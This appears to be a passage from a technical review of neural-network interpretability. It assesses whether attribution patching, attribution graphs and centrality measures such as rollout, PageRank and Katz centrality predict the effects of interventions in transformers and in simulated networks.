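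An intervention can also appear to have little effect because the score used to measure it is insensitive. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked the 324 heads of Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity, by how well their attention matched known links between genes. A score for predicting the effects of disturbing genes was 0.704 when the top five heads' attention was replaced with uniform weights, and 0.703 when the top ten heads' was. The paper concludes that the relevant computation is spread across the model. But zeroing the feed-forward output of three layers also gave 0.704, so the score may be insensitive to changes in the model.

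Controls help show whether a head's rank is meaningful. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* used half of the data to rank 144 heads by the effect of ablating each one, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.974 with the ranking from the other half. Ablating the top five heads had more effect than ablating random heads or other heads in the same layers, but the evidence that the top five were specific to the task was not robust. A stable ranking may therefore identify heads that matter for almost any text.

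Finding a control for a large group of heads is hard. One community in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. A control group with the same number of heads in each layer had to share 222 heads with it, and ablating the control destroyed 90.5% of the behaviour.

With good controls, different interventions can support the same conclusion. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used a method similar to patching to find heads that help a model infer abstract rules. Ablating the highest-ranked heads soon reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Ablating the lowest-ranked heads in the same layers did so only once almost all the heads were removed. The tests of necessity and sufficiency agreed here, unlike in Stöhr and colleagues' experiments, where seven heads were necessary but far from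 sufficient.

### When gradients replace patching

Patching every head separately takes a long time in a large model. Researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead, with a method called attribution patching. If an activation changes from $a$ to $a'$, the estimate is

$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a)$$

where $M$ is the output measure. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all the heads at once. Attribution graphs, whose edges measure estimated effects, often rely on the same kind of approximation.

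The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate over the whole patch. With $y = \max(x_1, x_2)$, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.9$, the gradient for $x_1$ is 1, so the estimated drop in output from setting $x_1$ to zero is 1. The actual drop is 0.1, because the output stays at 0.9 once $x_1$ falls below $x_2$.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the gradient estimates with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. Most of the error came from how later parts of the network responded to the patch, not from the patched component itself. The overall rankings agreed moderately, with Kendall rank correlations from 0.35 to 0.72, but the two methods could rank an individual head very differently. On the indirect-object task in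 GPT-2, patching ranked head 11 of layer 4 seventh, while the gradient estimate ranked it 27th.

Adding a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes, usually reduces the error. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, it cut the error from 18% to 12%, and applying the correction in five smaller steps cut it to 3%. On the same task in Pythia-410M, a single correction went too far and increased the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps reduced it to 18%.

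The approximation's reliability also varies between models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested it on two models that control robots. The correlation between the estimates and real patching effects was 0.97 in one and 0.10 in the other. Gradient-based rankings and centralities that use gradients as edge weights, such as PR-AG, therefore need to be checked against real patches in the model under study. If such a centrality disagrees with patching, the error may come from the gradients rather than the graph.

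## Graphs whose edges measure effects

Rollout and PageRank may be reasonable formulas applied to the wrong edges. Several groups have therefore kept the graph but replaced the attention weights with estimates of how much a node contributes to another node or affects the output. If centrality predicts the results of interventions better on these graphs, the attention weights were a large part of the problem.

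### Splitting vectors among tokens

The output of an attention block at position $i$ is a sum of parts, one for each position it reads from: $y_i = \sum_j y_{ij}$. The norm corrections of Kobayashi and colleagues measure the length of each part. ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà introduced in 2022, measures how close each part comes to the whole:

$$c_{ij} \propto \max\big(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - y_{ij}\|_1\big)$$

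where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If $y_i = (4, 1)$ is the sum of (3, 0) and (1, 1), the parts score 3 and 2, which gives them shares of 0.6 and 0.4. If the same vector is the sum of (5, 0) and (−1, 1), the first part scores 3 and the second scores 0, because (−1, 1) is no closer to (4, 1) than zero is. Yet removing the second part would change the output.

ALTI then multiplies the matrices of shares across layers, as rollout does. GlobEnc, by Modarressi and colleagues (2022), also uses rollout, but applies it to vector lengths measured after a layer's residual connections and normalisation. Their later method, DecompX (2023), carries a separate vector for each input token up to the classifier, instead of reducing the vectors to single numbers between layers. Contributions with opposite signs can therefore cancel, and each class gets its own scores.

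Azarkhalili and colleagues included GlobEnc and DecompX in their masking tests on five text datasets. The table gives the average fall in the probability of the predicted class.

| Score | What it combines | Top tokens masked (higher is better) | Bottom tokens masked (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | Attention weights, by rollout | 0.298 | 0.160 |
| GlobEnc | Vector lengths, by rollout | 0.366 | 0.126 |
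| DecompX | Vectors, without a centrality | 0.385 | 0.115 |
| PR-A | Attention weights, by PageRank | 0.379 | 0.115 |

Rollout did much better with vector lengths than with attention weights, so its poor results came partly from the edges. But PR-A, which uses no information about the vectors, did about as well as DecompX. On long film reviews, ordinary rollout even beat both decomposition methods when the top tokens were masked.

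Information flow routes, which Ferrando and Voita proposed in 2024, use ALTI's rule to score the edges through individual heads and feed-forward blocks. The method works backwards from the prediction and keeps only edges above a threshold. *Every Component Is a Lookup* tested the resulting token scores on GPT-2 small by zeroing the tokens' input vectors in 300 sentences, once starting from the highest-ranked token and once from the lowest. The area between the two probability curves was 0.084 for information flow routes, 0.049 and 0.066 for two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, and close to zero for a random ranking.

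The scores are good at finding tokens that matter, but they don't depend on which next word someone wants to explain. On sentences with three different names, one name got 7.2% of the credit whether the target was that name or another.

### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, estimates effects on the output directly. It applies the gradient shortcut for activation patching to connections instead of components. For a sender $u$ and a receiver $v$, the edge weight is

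$$e_{uv} = (z_u' - z_u)\cdot \nabla_v M$$

Here $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the sender's outputs on two matched texts, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the output measure with respect to the receiver's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Path patching tests them one at a time, but two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for all of them.

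On this graph, the simplest centrality, the sum of a component's outgoing edges, already estimates how much the model relies on that component. The sum equals the component's ordinary attribution-patching estimate, because a component can affect the prediction only through the components that take its output as input, counting the final prediction step as one of them. The edges must keep their signs, since a head with edges of +2 and −1.5 has an estimated effect of 0.5, but adding absolute values gives 3.5. Multiplying edges along paths would also be a mistake, because each edge already includes the effects downstream of its receiver.

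The edge weights still share the errors of the gradient estimate, and examining the two ends of an edge can't correct them. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of single neurons with the curvature of the whole network's response to changes in those neurons. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

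The nodes can also be features. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks and colleagues, used gradient estimates to select the features that matter for a task. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the circuits that Marks and colleagues then interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so most of the behaviour depended on parts of the model outside those circuits.

### Attribution graphs and their influence score

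In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built graphs of features for individual prompts. They worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the feed-forward blocks using features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. When the largest transcoder replaced the research model's feed-forward blocks, the model chose the same next token as before on about half of the test prompts.

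Ameisen and colleagues match the original model exactly on one prompt by adding the transcoder's errors back as constants and holding the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The nodes are input tokens, active features, errors and possible output tokens. An edge's weight is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target, summed over all routes through residual connections and attention heads.

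A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph with an influence score. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into every node to sum to one. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, with targets in rows and sources in columns, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The matrix $A^k$ contains the total weight of all paths with $k$ edges, so $B$ adds up paths of every length. A node's influence is the average of its entries in the rows of $B$ for the possible output tokens, weighted by each token's probability.

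This is a form of Katz centrality, a 1953 measure that adds up walks of every length. Katz centrality usually gives longer walks less weight, because a walk in a network with cycles can go on for ever. An attribution graph has no cycles, so the sum is finite without this reduction. Because the weights of the edges into a node sum to one, an entry of $B$ is also the probability that a random walk backwards from the target passes through the source. Rollout does the same calculation on the attention graph but scores only the input tokens, so the two methods differ mainly in what their edges measure.

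Suppose a token adds 1 to an output directly and also activates a feature that adds 3. The feature has no other input. With the nodes in the order token, feature, output, the matrices are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.75 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

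The token has an influence of 1 and the feature has 0.75. Removing the token lowers the output by 4, because it also switches off the feature, while removing only the feature lowers it by 3. The influence scores have the same 4-to-3 ratio as these effects. The direct edges alone would rank the feature (0.75) above the token (0.25).

If the token's direct contribution is −3 instead of +1, the two edges into the output have the same absolute value, so the token's influence is still 1 and the feature's is 0.5. But removing the token no longer changes the output, because its direct and indirect effects cancel. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would give both nodes an influence of 1 here.

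Keeping the signs would solve this problem, but it makes rescaling unstable. Contributions of 3 and −2 add up to 1, so dividing by their sum gives shares of 3 and −2, which can grow at every step back through the graph. UNPACK, the method in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, keeps the signs but doesn't let the divisor fall below 80% of the sum of the absolute values. In this example, the shares become 0.75 and −0.5, which are stable but no longer add up to 1.

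### How well influence predicts ablation

Ameisen and colleagues tested the influence score on 20 prompts by ablating each feature and measuring the change in the model's output probabilities. Influence correlated most strongly with this change, followed by the feature's direct edge to the output and then its activation. They plot these correlations but don't state their values.

They also tested effects between features by ablating one feature and measuring the relative change in another. Across the 20 prompts, this change had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the first feature's influence on the second. They reported no baseline for this test.

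The test's design helps produce a high correlation. Ameisen and colleagues held attention fixed during the ablations, as they had when building the graph. They note that the experiment is therefore almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because the graph and the ablation use the same fixed connections. The more meaningful test is whether influence also predicts effects that pass through other features, but the 0.72 correlation combines direct and indirect effects.

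*DifFRACT* (2026) ran a related test on FLUX.1[schnell], an image-generation model. The paper compared influence with the effects of ablation in the original model for 870 pairs of nodes in each graph, and reports agreement comparable to what Ameisen and colleagues found.

Longer chains of effects are harder to predict. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the resulting changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences between the two models grew considerably over later layers.

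Groups of features often had the effects expected from the graph. For "36+59=", the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku had one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 changed only the last digit of the answer, from 95 to 98. However, Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative values to change an answer, because setting them to zero did too little. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

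### GraphGhost: PageRank on traced graphs

In *GraphGhost*, Dai, Long and colleagues (2025) applied degree and PageRank to graphs they built with transcoders. They traced the contributions behind five language models' answers to maths, logic and science questions, then merged the traces. Each node in the merged graph is a token at a layer, such as "the" at layer 26, and represents every occurrence of that token. An edge's weight is the sum of the traced contributions between its two nodes over all the questions. Dai and colleagues rescaled each row of edge weights to sum to one, and reversed the edges to the outputs before running PageRank.

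Function words and punctuation were near the top of both rankings. For Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic word problems, the ten nodes with the highest PageRank included "the", "0" and the colon, each at two layers.

Frequency could explain much of this. A common word appears in many traces, so it collects links from many nodes even if it contributes little to each answer. A rare word that determines one answer may appear in only one trace. Rescaling the rows doesn't correct for this, because a common word can still receive weight from many rows.

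To test the ranking, Dai and colleagues set a node's activations to zero wherever its token appeared and had another language model judge whether the answer changed. The table shows the average share of answers that changed.

| Model | Nodes ranked 1–10 | Nodes ranked 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 34% |
| Llama-8B | 28% | 25% |

Higher-ranked nodes had larger effects, although the difference was small in Llama-8B. But Dai and colleagues didn't mute random nodes or nodes matched for frequency. Muting a common token changes many positions in a text, so it would do more damage whatever the token's place in the graph. Depth may also matter. In Qwen3-0.6B's ranking for arithmetic problems, the average layer was 25.8 for the top ten nodes and 24.1 for the next ten, and muting the full stop in this model's upper layers changed more answers than muting it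 in the lower ones.

A large effect also doesn't show that a node helped the model reason. Muting "the" at layer 20 made Qwen3-0.6B switch to Chinese partway through an answer. In another case, the model counted scissors as crayons and answered 19, but muting the full stop at layer 25 made it give the correct total of 17.

Dai and colleagues also compared the traces with attention by giving the models only selected tokens and checking whether the answers stayed the same. The traced tokens preserved the answers better than tokens with high last-layer attention, which did about as well as random tokens on maths problems. This is evidence for measuring contributions instead of attention, but not for using PageRank, since the tracing itself selected the tokens.

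### Thresholds and missing parts

Effect-weighted edges describe a single run of the model, and they can mispredict the effect of a large change to that run. A transcoder feature is active only when its input exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 and two tokens contribute 1 each. The graph gives each token half the credit, but removing either one lowers the input to 1 and turns the feature off.

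Inactive features cause a different problem because the graph leaves them out, so no score can rank them. Ameisen and colleagues describe features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represent being unable to answer a question, which features for well-known people suppress. The model may answer a question about Michael Jordan partly because these features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name.

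The transcoder's errors also limit the graph. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a backward walk that reaches it can't continue to the input. In one example graph, 61% of the influence reached the input tokens, compared with 37% when the transcoders were trained separately for each layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the errors are specific to one input, so the local replacement model matches the original only on that input. The match is exact because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss, so it isn't evidence that the features explain the output.

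Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling, and it refused. They couldn't trace the refusal to its source because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

A graph can also use the model's own neurons as nodes. If it includes all of them, it needs no error nodes but becomes very large. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared smaller graphs with roughly 10 to 100 active units per token. One family of transcoders left less of the influence unexplained than neurons did, but another family didn't.

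### Tracing why a head attends

Holding attention fixed often removes the most important part of the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph connects the first "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't connect the features that made the model attend to that word. An influence score will therefore underrate "Aunt" if that word mainly directs attention.

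Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by splitting the match score between two positions into interactions between features:

$$x_q W_Q W_K^\top x_k^\top = \sum_{f,g} a_f a_g\; v_f W_Q W_K^\top v_g^\top + \text{bias and error terms}$$

The features $f$ are active at the position that attends, and the features $g$ are active at the position it attends to. Each feature has an activation $a$ and a direction $v$. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge of the attribution graph, so a researcher can find the heads that carry an effect and then see which features made them attend.

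For the "Sally" prompt, the relevant heads responded to names, and in particular to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of selected heads, and the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. They had to change roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads otherwise compensate.

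They also found heads that compare a statement with the facts. When the model judged whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended to "banana" if the colour matched and others if it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

These interactions don't fit easily into an ordinary graph. A match score multiplies a query feature by a key feature, so both are necessary. If their values are 2 and 3, the product is 6, and removing either one removes all 6. The two separate effects add up to 12, so dividing the 6 between the features requires a choice about how much to assign to each. Softmax also complicates this, because a position can lose attention when another position's match score rises. Kamath and colleagues can't yet find the most important of these competing effects automatically.

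Other researchers try to reduce the number of interactions. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) identifies low-dimensional signals that make heads attend to particular tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small sets of directions that represent interpretable properties and measures how much each adds to a match score.

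Researchers can also change the attention itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained a model to use fewer attention connections. Accounting for 90% of the attribution then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. But the simpler graph describes the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaced both the attention and the feed-forward blocks of a two-layer model with sparse units. This was enough to trace how the model repeats a pattern from earlier in the text, but the model was too small to show much else.

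UNPACK includes attention in its graph by following a head's query, key and value inputs separately and giving each a third of the credit. This split is a convention, like rollout's equal split between attention and the residual connection. On the indirect-object task, UNPACK found the connections that Wang and colleagues had established by path patching. For example, the heads that redirect the name movers ranked first among the other heads feeding the name movers' queries, but only tenth among those feeding their keys.

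*Every Component Is a Lookup* also provides the best evidence so far for a centrality on this kind of graph. Its interaction scores are weighted degrees, since each is the sum of a component's connection strengths, and they closely matched the effects of knockouts. The test favoured the scores, however, because the knockouts removed the same contributions that the edges measure, and because the tested components in each layer covered a wide range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation. It also measured average damage over ordinary text, so it doesn't show what a model relies on in a single prediction.

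Components in the first layer had high credit on every prompt, with or without a repeated name. But the heads that path patching had identified in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the traced inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often when no name was repeated. Comparing matched texts can therefore separate a constant contribution from one that depends on the task, but not every task has a suitable control text.

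## Simulated networks with known causal effects

Ablation and patching only estimate what a transformer relies on, and the estimates vary with the replacement value and the output measure. In a simulated network, researchers write the rules, so they can calculate each node's true effect and compare it with the node's centrality. Although none of the systems in this section is a transformer, they show which features of a network or process affect whether centrality matches a node's true effect, and attention graphs share some of those features.

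### Random causal graphs

In *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, Dablander and Hinne (2019) generated random networks of 10 to 50 nodes whose arrows represent causes. The networks had no cycles, and each node's value was a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise. They used four common types of network: those with links placed at random, small-world networks (short paths and many triangles), those with a few hubs, and those in which nearby nodes are more likely to connect.

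Dablander and Hinne aimed their study at psychology and neuroscience, where researchers often have measurements of symptoms or brain regions but don't know the causal arrows between them. They therefore drew 5,000 observations from each network and used them to estimate an undirected network, in which an edge joins two variables that remain correlated when all the others are held fixed. They then calculated degree, strength (weighted degree), closeness (which is high when a node is a short distance from the others), betweenness and eigenvector centrality. They measured a node's true effect in the original network by how much the joint distribution of all the variables changed when they cut the node's outgoing arrows. They repeated every combination of network type, size and density 500 times.

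The average rank correlation between centrality and true effect was mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, and 80% of runs fell between about −0.1 and 0.7. In networks of 30 or more nodes, the correlation fell as density rose and eventually became negative. Eigenvector centrality was the exception, as its correlation rose with density in larger networks. In most settings, the most central node was no more likely than a random one to have the largest effect.

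A three-node example shows how the other measures go wrong. Suppose A and B are independent causes of C, which affects nothing, with C = A + B + noise, and A, B and the noise each have a variance of 1. In the estimated network, C has edges of 0.71 to both A and B, and A and B share an edge of −0.5 because among cases with the same value of C, a higher A means a lower B. Adding up absolute weights gives A and B a strength of 1.21 each and C a strength of 1.41, so the only node without any effect ranks first. In dense networks, the nodes at the end of the causal chains have more causes and so gain more edges. Dablander and Hinne think this is why the correlations turn negative.

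Dablander and Hinne suggest that eigenvector centrality does better because it passes some of this extra weight back to the causes. It still ranks C first in the three-node example, so its advantage must depend on having a larger network. The advantage also depended on the weights, which averaged 0.3 in the main simulations. The strong correlation did not appear when they averaged zero. Dablander and Hinne consider a zero average unrealistic for real data, but it may be the more relevant setting here because contributions inside a transformer can have either sign.

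The edge directions in an attention graph are known, so they don't have to be estimated from correlations. Rollout and attention flow therefore avoid the errors caused by missing directions and extra edges. PR-A, the PageRank score for the layered graph, is more prone to these errors because its algorithm makes every edge two-way. If the directions and weights are both known, a centrality can even be exact in this kind of model, because the effect of one node on another is the sum, over all paths between them, of the product of the weights along each path. The same is true in the averaging model for which rollout is exact. The study is therefore strong evidence against inferring causes from a network estimated from correlations, but much weaker evidence against using centrality on a graph with known directions.

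### One system, several diagrams

The arrows in causal loop diagrams are also known, but people decide which nodes to draw. Public health researchers use these diagrams to show how factors such as income, diet and social norms affect one another, and they increasingly use centrality to find leverage points, where a small change could shift the whole system. Crielaard, Quax and colleagues (2023), in *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams*, found 29 papers that did this, 22 of them published since 2021. They tested whether centrality gave the same answer for five diagrams of one system, but didn't calculate where the true leverage points were. In that system, norms about body weight affect eating and exercise, and people's weight in turn affects the norms.

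One diagram was the baseline, another added intermediate steps such as energy intake, a third also added age and height, a fourth merged eating and exercise into one factor, and a fifth left out a factor that was only the difference between two others. Betweenness ranked the factors differently from one diagram to another. Adding the intermediate steps alone moved body mass index above the group norm in the ranking, which would favour helping individuals to change their diet over a community campaign. Closeness rankings were also inconsistent when the direction of the arrows was ignored. When direction was included, the top factor among those common to all five diagrams was the same in four of them, although Crielaard and colleagues suspect that this was a coincidence.

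The fifth diagram is the clearest test, because it gives the same equations as the baseline. Every intervention must have the same effect in both, so any difference between their rankings comes from how the network is drawn. Attention graphs involve similar choices, such as whether to add identity edges or average the heads. In the three-token example, adding identity edges moved token 3 from last place to first in rollout, although the model was the same.

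Software defaults can also affect the result. In the network-analysis package NetworkX, closeness by default measures how easily other nodes can reach a node, so it finds the most influenced factor unless the user reverses the arrows. TokenRank has a similar ambiguity between its incoming and outgoing versions.

Crielaard and colleagues also list six conflicts between the diagrams and the assumptions behind betweenness and closeness. Two of them apply to attention graphs too. The measures don't distinguish positive effects from negative ones, and they score one factor at a time, so they can't show whether two interventions would reinforce each other or cancel out.

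### The same wiring under different rules

Even a complete and correct graph may not determine which nodes matter. Harush and Barzel (2017), in *Dynamic patterns of information flow in complex networks*, kept the wiring the same and changed how the nodes interact. In their general model, the activity $x_i$ of node $i$ changes according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = M_0(x_i) + \sum_j A_{ij}\,M_1(x_i)\,M_2(x_j)$$

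where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the edge from $j$ to $i$, $M_0$ describes what a node does on its own, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ describe how one node affects another. They disturbed each node $n$ slightly and measured the total response of the network, $Z_n$. Then they did the same with node $i$ frozen at its usual activity, which gave a response of $Z_n^{\{i\}}$. The flow through node $i$ is the average share of the response that disappears:

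$$F_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{Z_n - Z_n^{\{i\}}}{Z_n}$$

This measures how much a node passes on, which can differ from how much it starts. Path patching blocks routes in a similar way.

Harush and Barzel showed that, in undirected networks, $F_i$ is on average proportional to $S_i^\omega$, where $S_i$ is the node's weighted degree and the exponent $\omega$ depends only on the rules of interaction. The table gives $\omega$ for six sets of rules and what each value implies for a hub with 100 times the weighted degree of another node.

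| Rules | $\omega$ | Flow through the hub, relative to the other node |
|---|---|---|
| Population growth | 5/3 | About 2,150 times as much |
| Gene regulation, gradual response | 2/3 | About 22 times as much |
| Epidemic with reinfection | 0 | The same |
| Biochemical reactions | 0 | The same |
| Species that help each other | −1 | One hundredth as much |
| Gene regulation, steep response | −1 | One hundredth as much |

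The two models of gene regulation differ only in the exponent $h$ in the signal a gene sends, $x^h/(1+x^h)$, where $x$ is the gene's activity. The exponent is 1/3 in the gradual version and 2 in the steep one. A hub receives more input, so its activity is higher. Suppose an ordinary gene has an activity of 1 and a hub has an activity of 10, and each rises by 10%. In the gradual version, their signals rise by similar amounts, 0.008 and 0.007. In the steep version, the ordinary gene's signal rises by 0.048 and the hub's by only 0.002, because the hub's signal is already close to its maximum. The change in the hub's activity therefore has little effect on other genes, even though the hub has many connections.

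The predictions held in 24 combinations of rules and networks, including real protein, social and plant–pollinator networks. They are exact only for randomly wired networks and small disturbances, and strong clustering reduces the role of hubs. Still, degree alone couldn't have shown whether hubs carried most of the flow or almost none.

In a transformer, the attention weights correspond roughly to $A_{ij}$, and the value matrices and feed-forward blocks to the functions $M$. Rollout, flow and PR-A therefore use $A_{ij}$ but not $M$. But once Harush and Barzel knew $M$, a simple function of degree predicted the flow in their networks well, so a centrality that took the rest of the transformer into account might do the same.

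### Small pushes and pinned nodes

Van Elteren, Quax and Sloot found in *Dynamic importance of network nodes is poorly predicted by static structural features* (2021) that the ranking of nodes can also depend on how hard an experimenter pushes them. They simulated the Ising model, a model of magnets from physics, in which each node is either up or down and tends to match its neighbours, with some randomness. They used 16 random networks of ten nodes and a twelve-node network of depressive symptoms, estimated from a survey of bereaved and married people. They pushed one node at a time towards one state, released it, and added up how far every node's state probabilities differed from normal until the effect faded. They called the node with the largest total the driver.

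A soft intervention adds a force to a node while its neighbours still influence it, whereas a hard intervention holds the node in one state. With soft interventions, the node with the highest degree, closeness, betweenness or eigenvector centrality was usually not the driver. These measures predicted the driver much better with hard interventions.

Hubs respond weakly to a soft push because their neighbours hold them in place. In a simple version of the model, the probability that a node is up is $1/(1+e^{-2h})$, where $h$ is the number of neighbours that are up minus the number that are down. If a node has one neighbour, which is up, the probability is 0.88, and a downward push of 0.5 lowers it to 0.73. If it has five neighbours, all up, the probability is 0.99995, and the same push lowers it by less than 0.0001. Nodes with very few connections are easy to move but can't affect many others,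 so the drivers tend to have an intermediate number of connections. Quax, Apolloni and Sloot (2013) had already reached this conclusion mathematically for infinite networks without loops, in *The diminishing role of hubs in dynamical processes on complex networks*.

This result depends partly on what counts as an equal intervention. Van Elteren and colleagues applied the same force to every node, which favours nodes with few connections. They acknowledge that hubs might have larger effects if the intervention shifted every node's probability by the same amount. Rollout's accuracy in the averaging model also depended on how much each token changed.

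Centrality's success under hard interventions is also less encouraging than it sounds, because centrality was predicting effects in a system that no longer behaved normally. An Ising network normally switches now and then between mostly up and mostly down, but the switching stopped when van Elteren and colleagues pinned one node. In the symptom network at a medium noise level, the driver was "feeling sad" under soft interventions but "feeling disliked" under hard ones. Zero ablation also risks disrupting a transformer's normal behavior.

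Van Elteren and colleagues compared the centralities with a measure calculated from observations of the undisturbed network, without using its wiring. The measure adds up over time how much information a node's state gives about the state of the whole network. For nearly every random network, it identified the driver perfectly for at least one intervention size. Allowing any size makes the test easier to pass, but the centralities had the same advantage and sometimes still failed. Like the centralities, though, the measure did well only for some interventions, and it mostly failed for hard ones. The study also covers only one set of rules and very small networks.

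### When the formula fits the process

These failures are consistent with Borgatti's argument that a centrality measure works when things move through the network in the way its formula assumes. In his typology, traffic can follow shortest paths, paths that never repeat a node, trails that may repeat a node but not an edge, or walks that may repeat both. It can spread by moving from one node to the next, by being copied to one neighbour at a time, or by being copied to all neighbours at once.

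Closeness, like betweenness, uses shortest paths, but Bockholt and Zweig explain that it also suits copying to all neighbours, because one of the copies will always take the shortest path. *Rethinking centrality* compares PageRank, which assumes that an item moves from node to node, with Alpha-Centrality, a relative of Katz centrality that assumes the item is copied. Alpha-Centrality gave better rankings on data from two networks where users broadcast information, as expected from the formulas.

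In an attention graph, every route from the readout position to an input token has exactly one edge per layer, so no route can repeat a node and all routes have the same number of edges. This makes the typology's four kinds of route the same unless a method treats the weights as distances. The distinction between moving and copying still matters. But the typology has no category for nodes that transform what they receive or for messages that cancel each other out, and both happen in a transformer.

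Traffic also differs from reliance. *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality* summarises Borgatti's approach in two questions: how often does traffic pass through a node, and how long does it take to get there? A centrality measure could be accurate on both without predicting what happens when the node is removed, because traffic may take another route.

### Finding the best spreaders

Epidemics are the best-known case in which centrality predicts a real effect in simulations. Bi, Jiao and Zhou (2025), in *Performances and Correlations of Centrality Measures in Complex Networks*, tested 16 centralities on 80 real networks of about 100 to 6,300 nodes. In their model, an infected node has one chance to infect each neighbour and then recovers for good. They set the infection probability near the threshold at which an outbreak can spread widely. Well below the threshold, a node's influence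 depends almost entirely on its number of neighbours, and well above it, the disease reaches most of the network wherever it starts.

A node's influence was defined as the average number of nodes infected in outbreaks that began with it. The centralities that best matched this influence were LocalRank, which counts nodes up to four steps away, subgraph centrality, which counts walks that return to the node, and Katz centrality. Katz centrality can match influence well because its formula is close to a description of how the disease spreads. It gives a walk of $k$ edges a weight of $\alpha^k$, and if each contact passes on the disease with probability $\beta$, the chance that it travels along a given path of $k$ edges is $\beta^k$. However, Katz centrality also counts walks that return to nodes that have already recovered.

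Harush and Barzel simulated an epidemic in which recovery was permanent, on the network of flights between 1,292 airports. At the start, most of the flow went through the hubs. Later, the hubs had already been infected and could no longer pass on the disease, so more of the flow went through small airports. They conclude that immunising hubs works only in the early stages. The network stayed the same, so no centrality calculated from its connections alone could have tracked this change.

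Bi and colleagues also started outbreaks from several nodes at once, choosing the nodes with the highest scores on each measure. For sets of up to 50 nodes, the best measures were leverage centrality, which compares a node's degree with its neighbours' degrees; collective influence, whose scores are recalculated after each choice; and cycle ratio, which is based on short loops. Collective influence had been one of the worst measures for single nodes. Across all 16 measures, those that did well with single nodes tended to do badly with sets (Kendall rank correlation −0.42).

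The reason is that the best individual spreaders can infect many of the same nodes. Suppose A can infect nodes 1 to 10, B can infect nodes 1 to 9, and C can infect nodes 11 to 15. Individually, A and B are the best spreaders, but together they reach only ten nodes, while A and C reach fifteen. The top nodes under LocalRank and subgraph centrality were often close together, whereas those under leverage centrality and collective influence were spread across the network. Choosing distant nodes isn't enough, though. The top nodes under eccentricity, which depends on the distance to the farthest node, were also widely separated, but eccentricity came third from last at finding good sets.

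Tests of attention scores often have the same mismatch, because the scores are assigned to tokens individually while the tests mask or keep many tokens at once. The closest parallel is a sufficiency test, which keeps only the top-ranked tokens. If two of them carry the same information, keeping both leaves less room for tokens that carry something different. A ranking could therefore be correct for every token and still produce a poor set. Rollout, flow and PageRank don't correct for this overlap.

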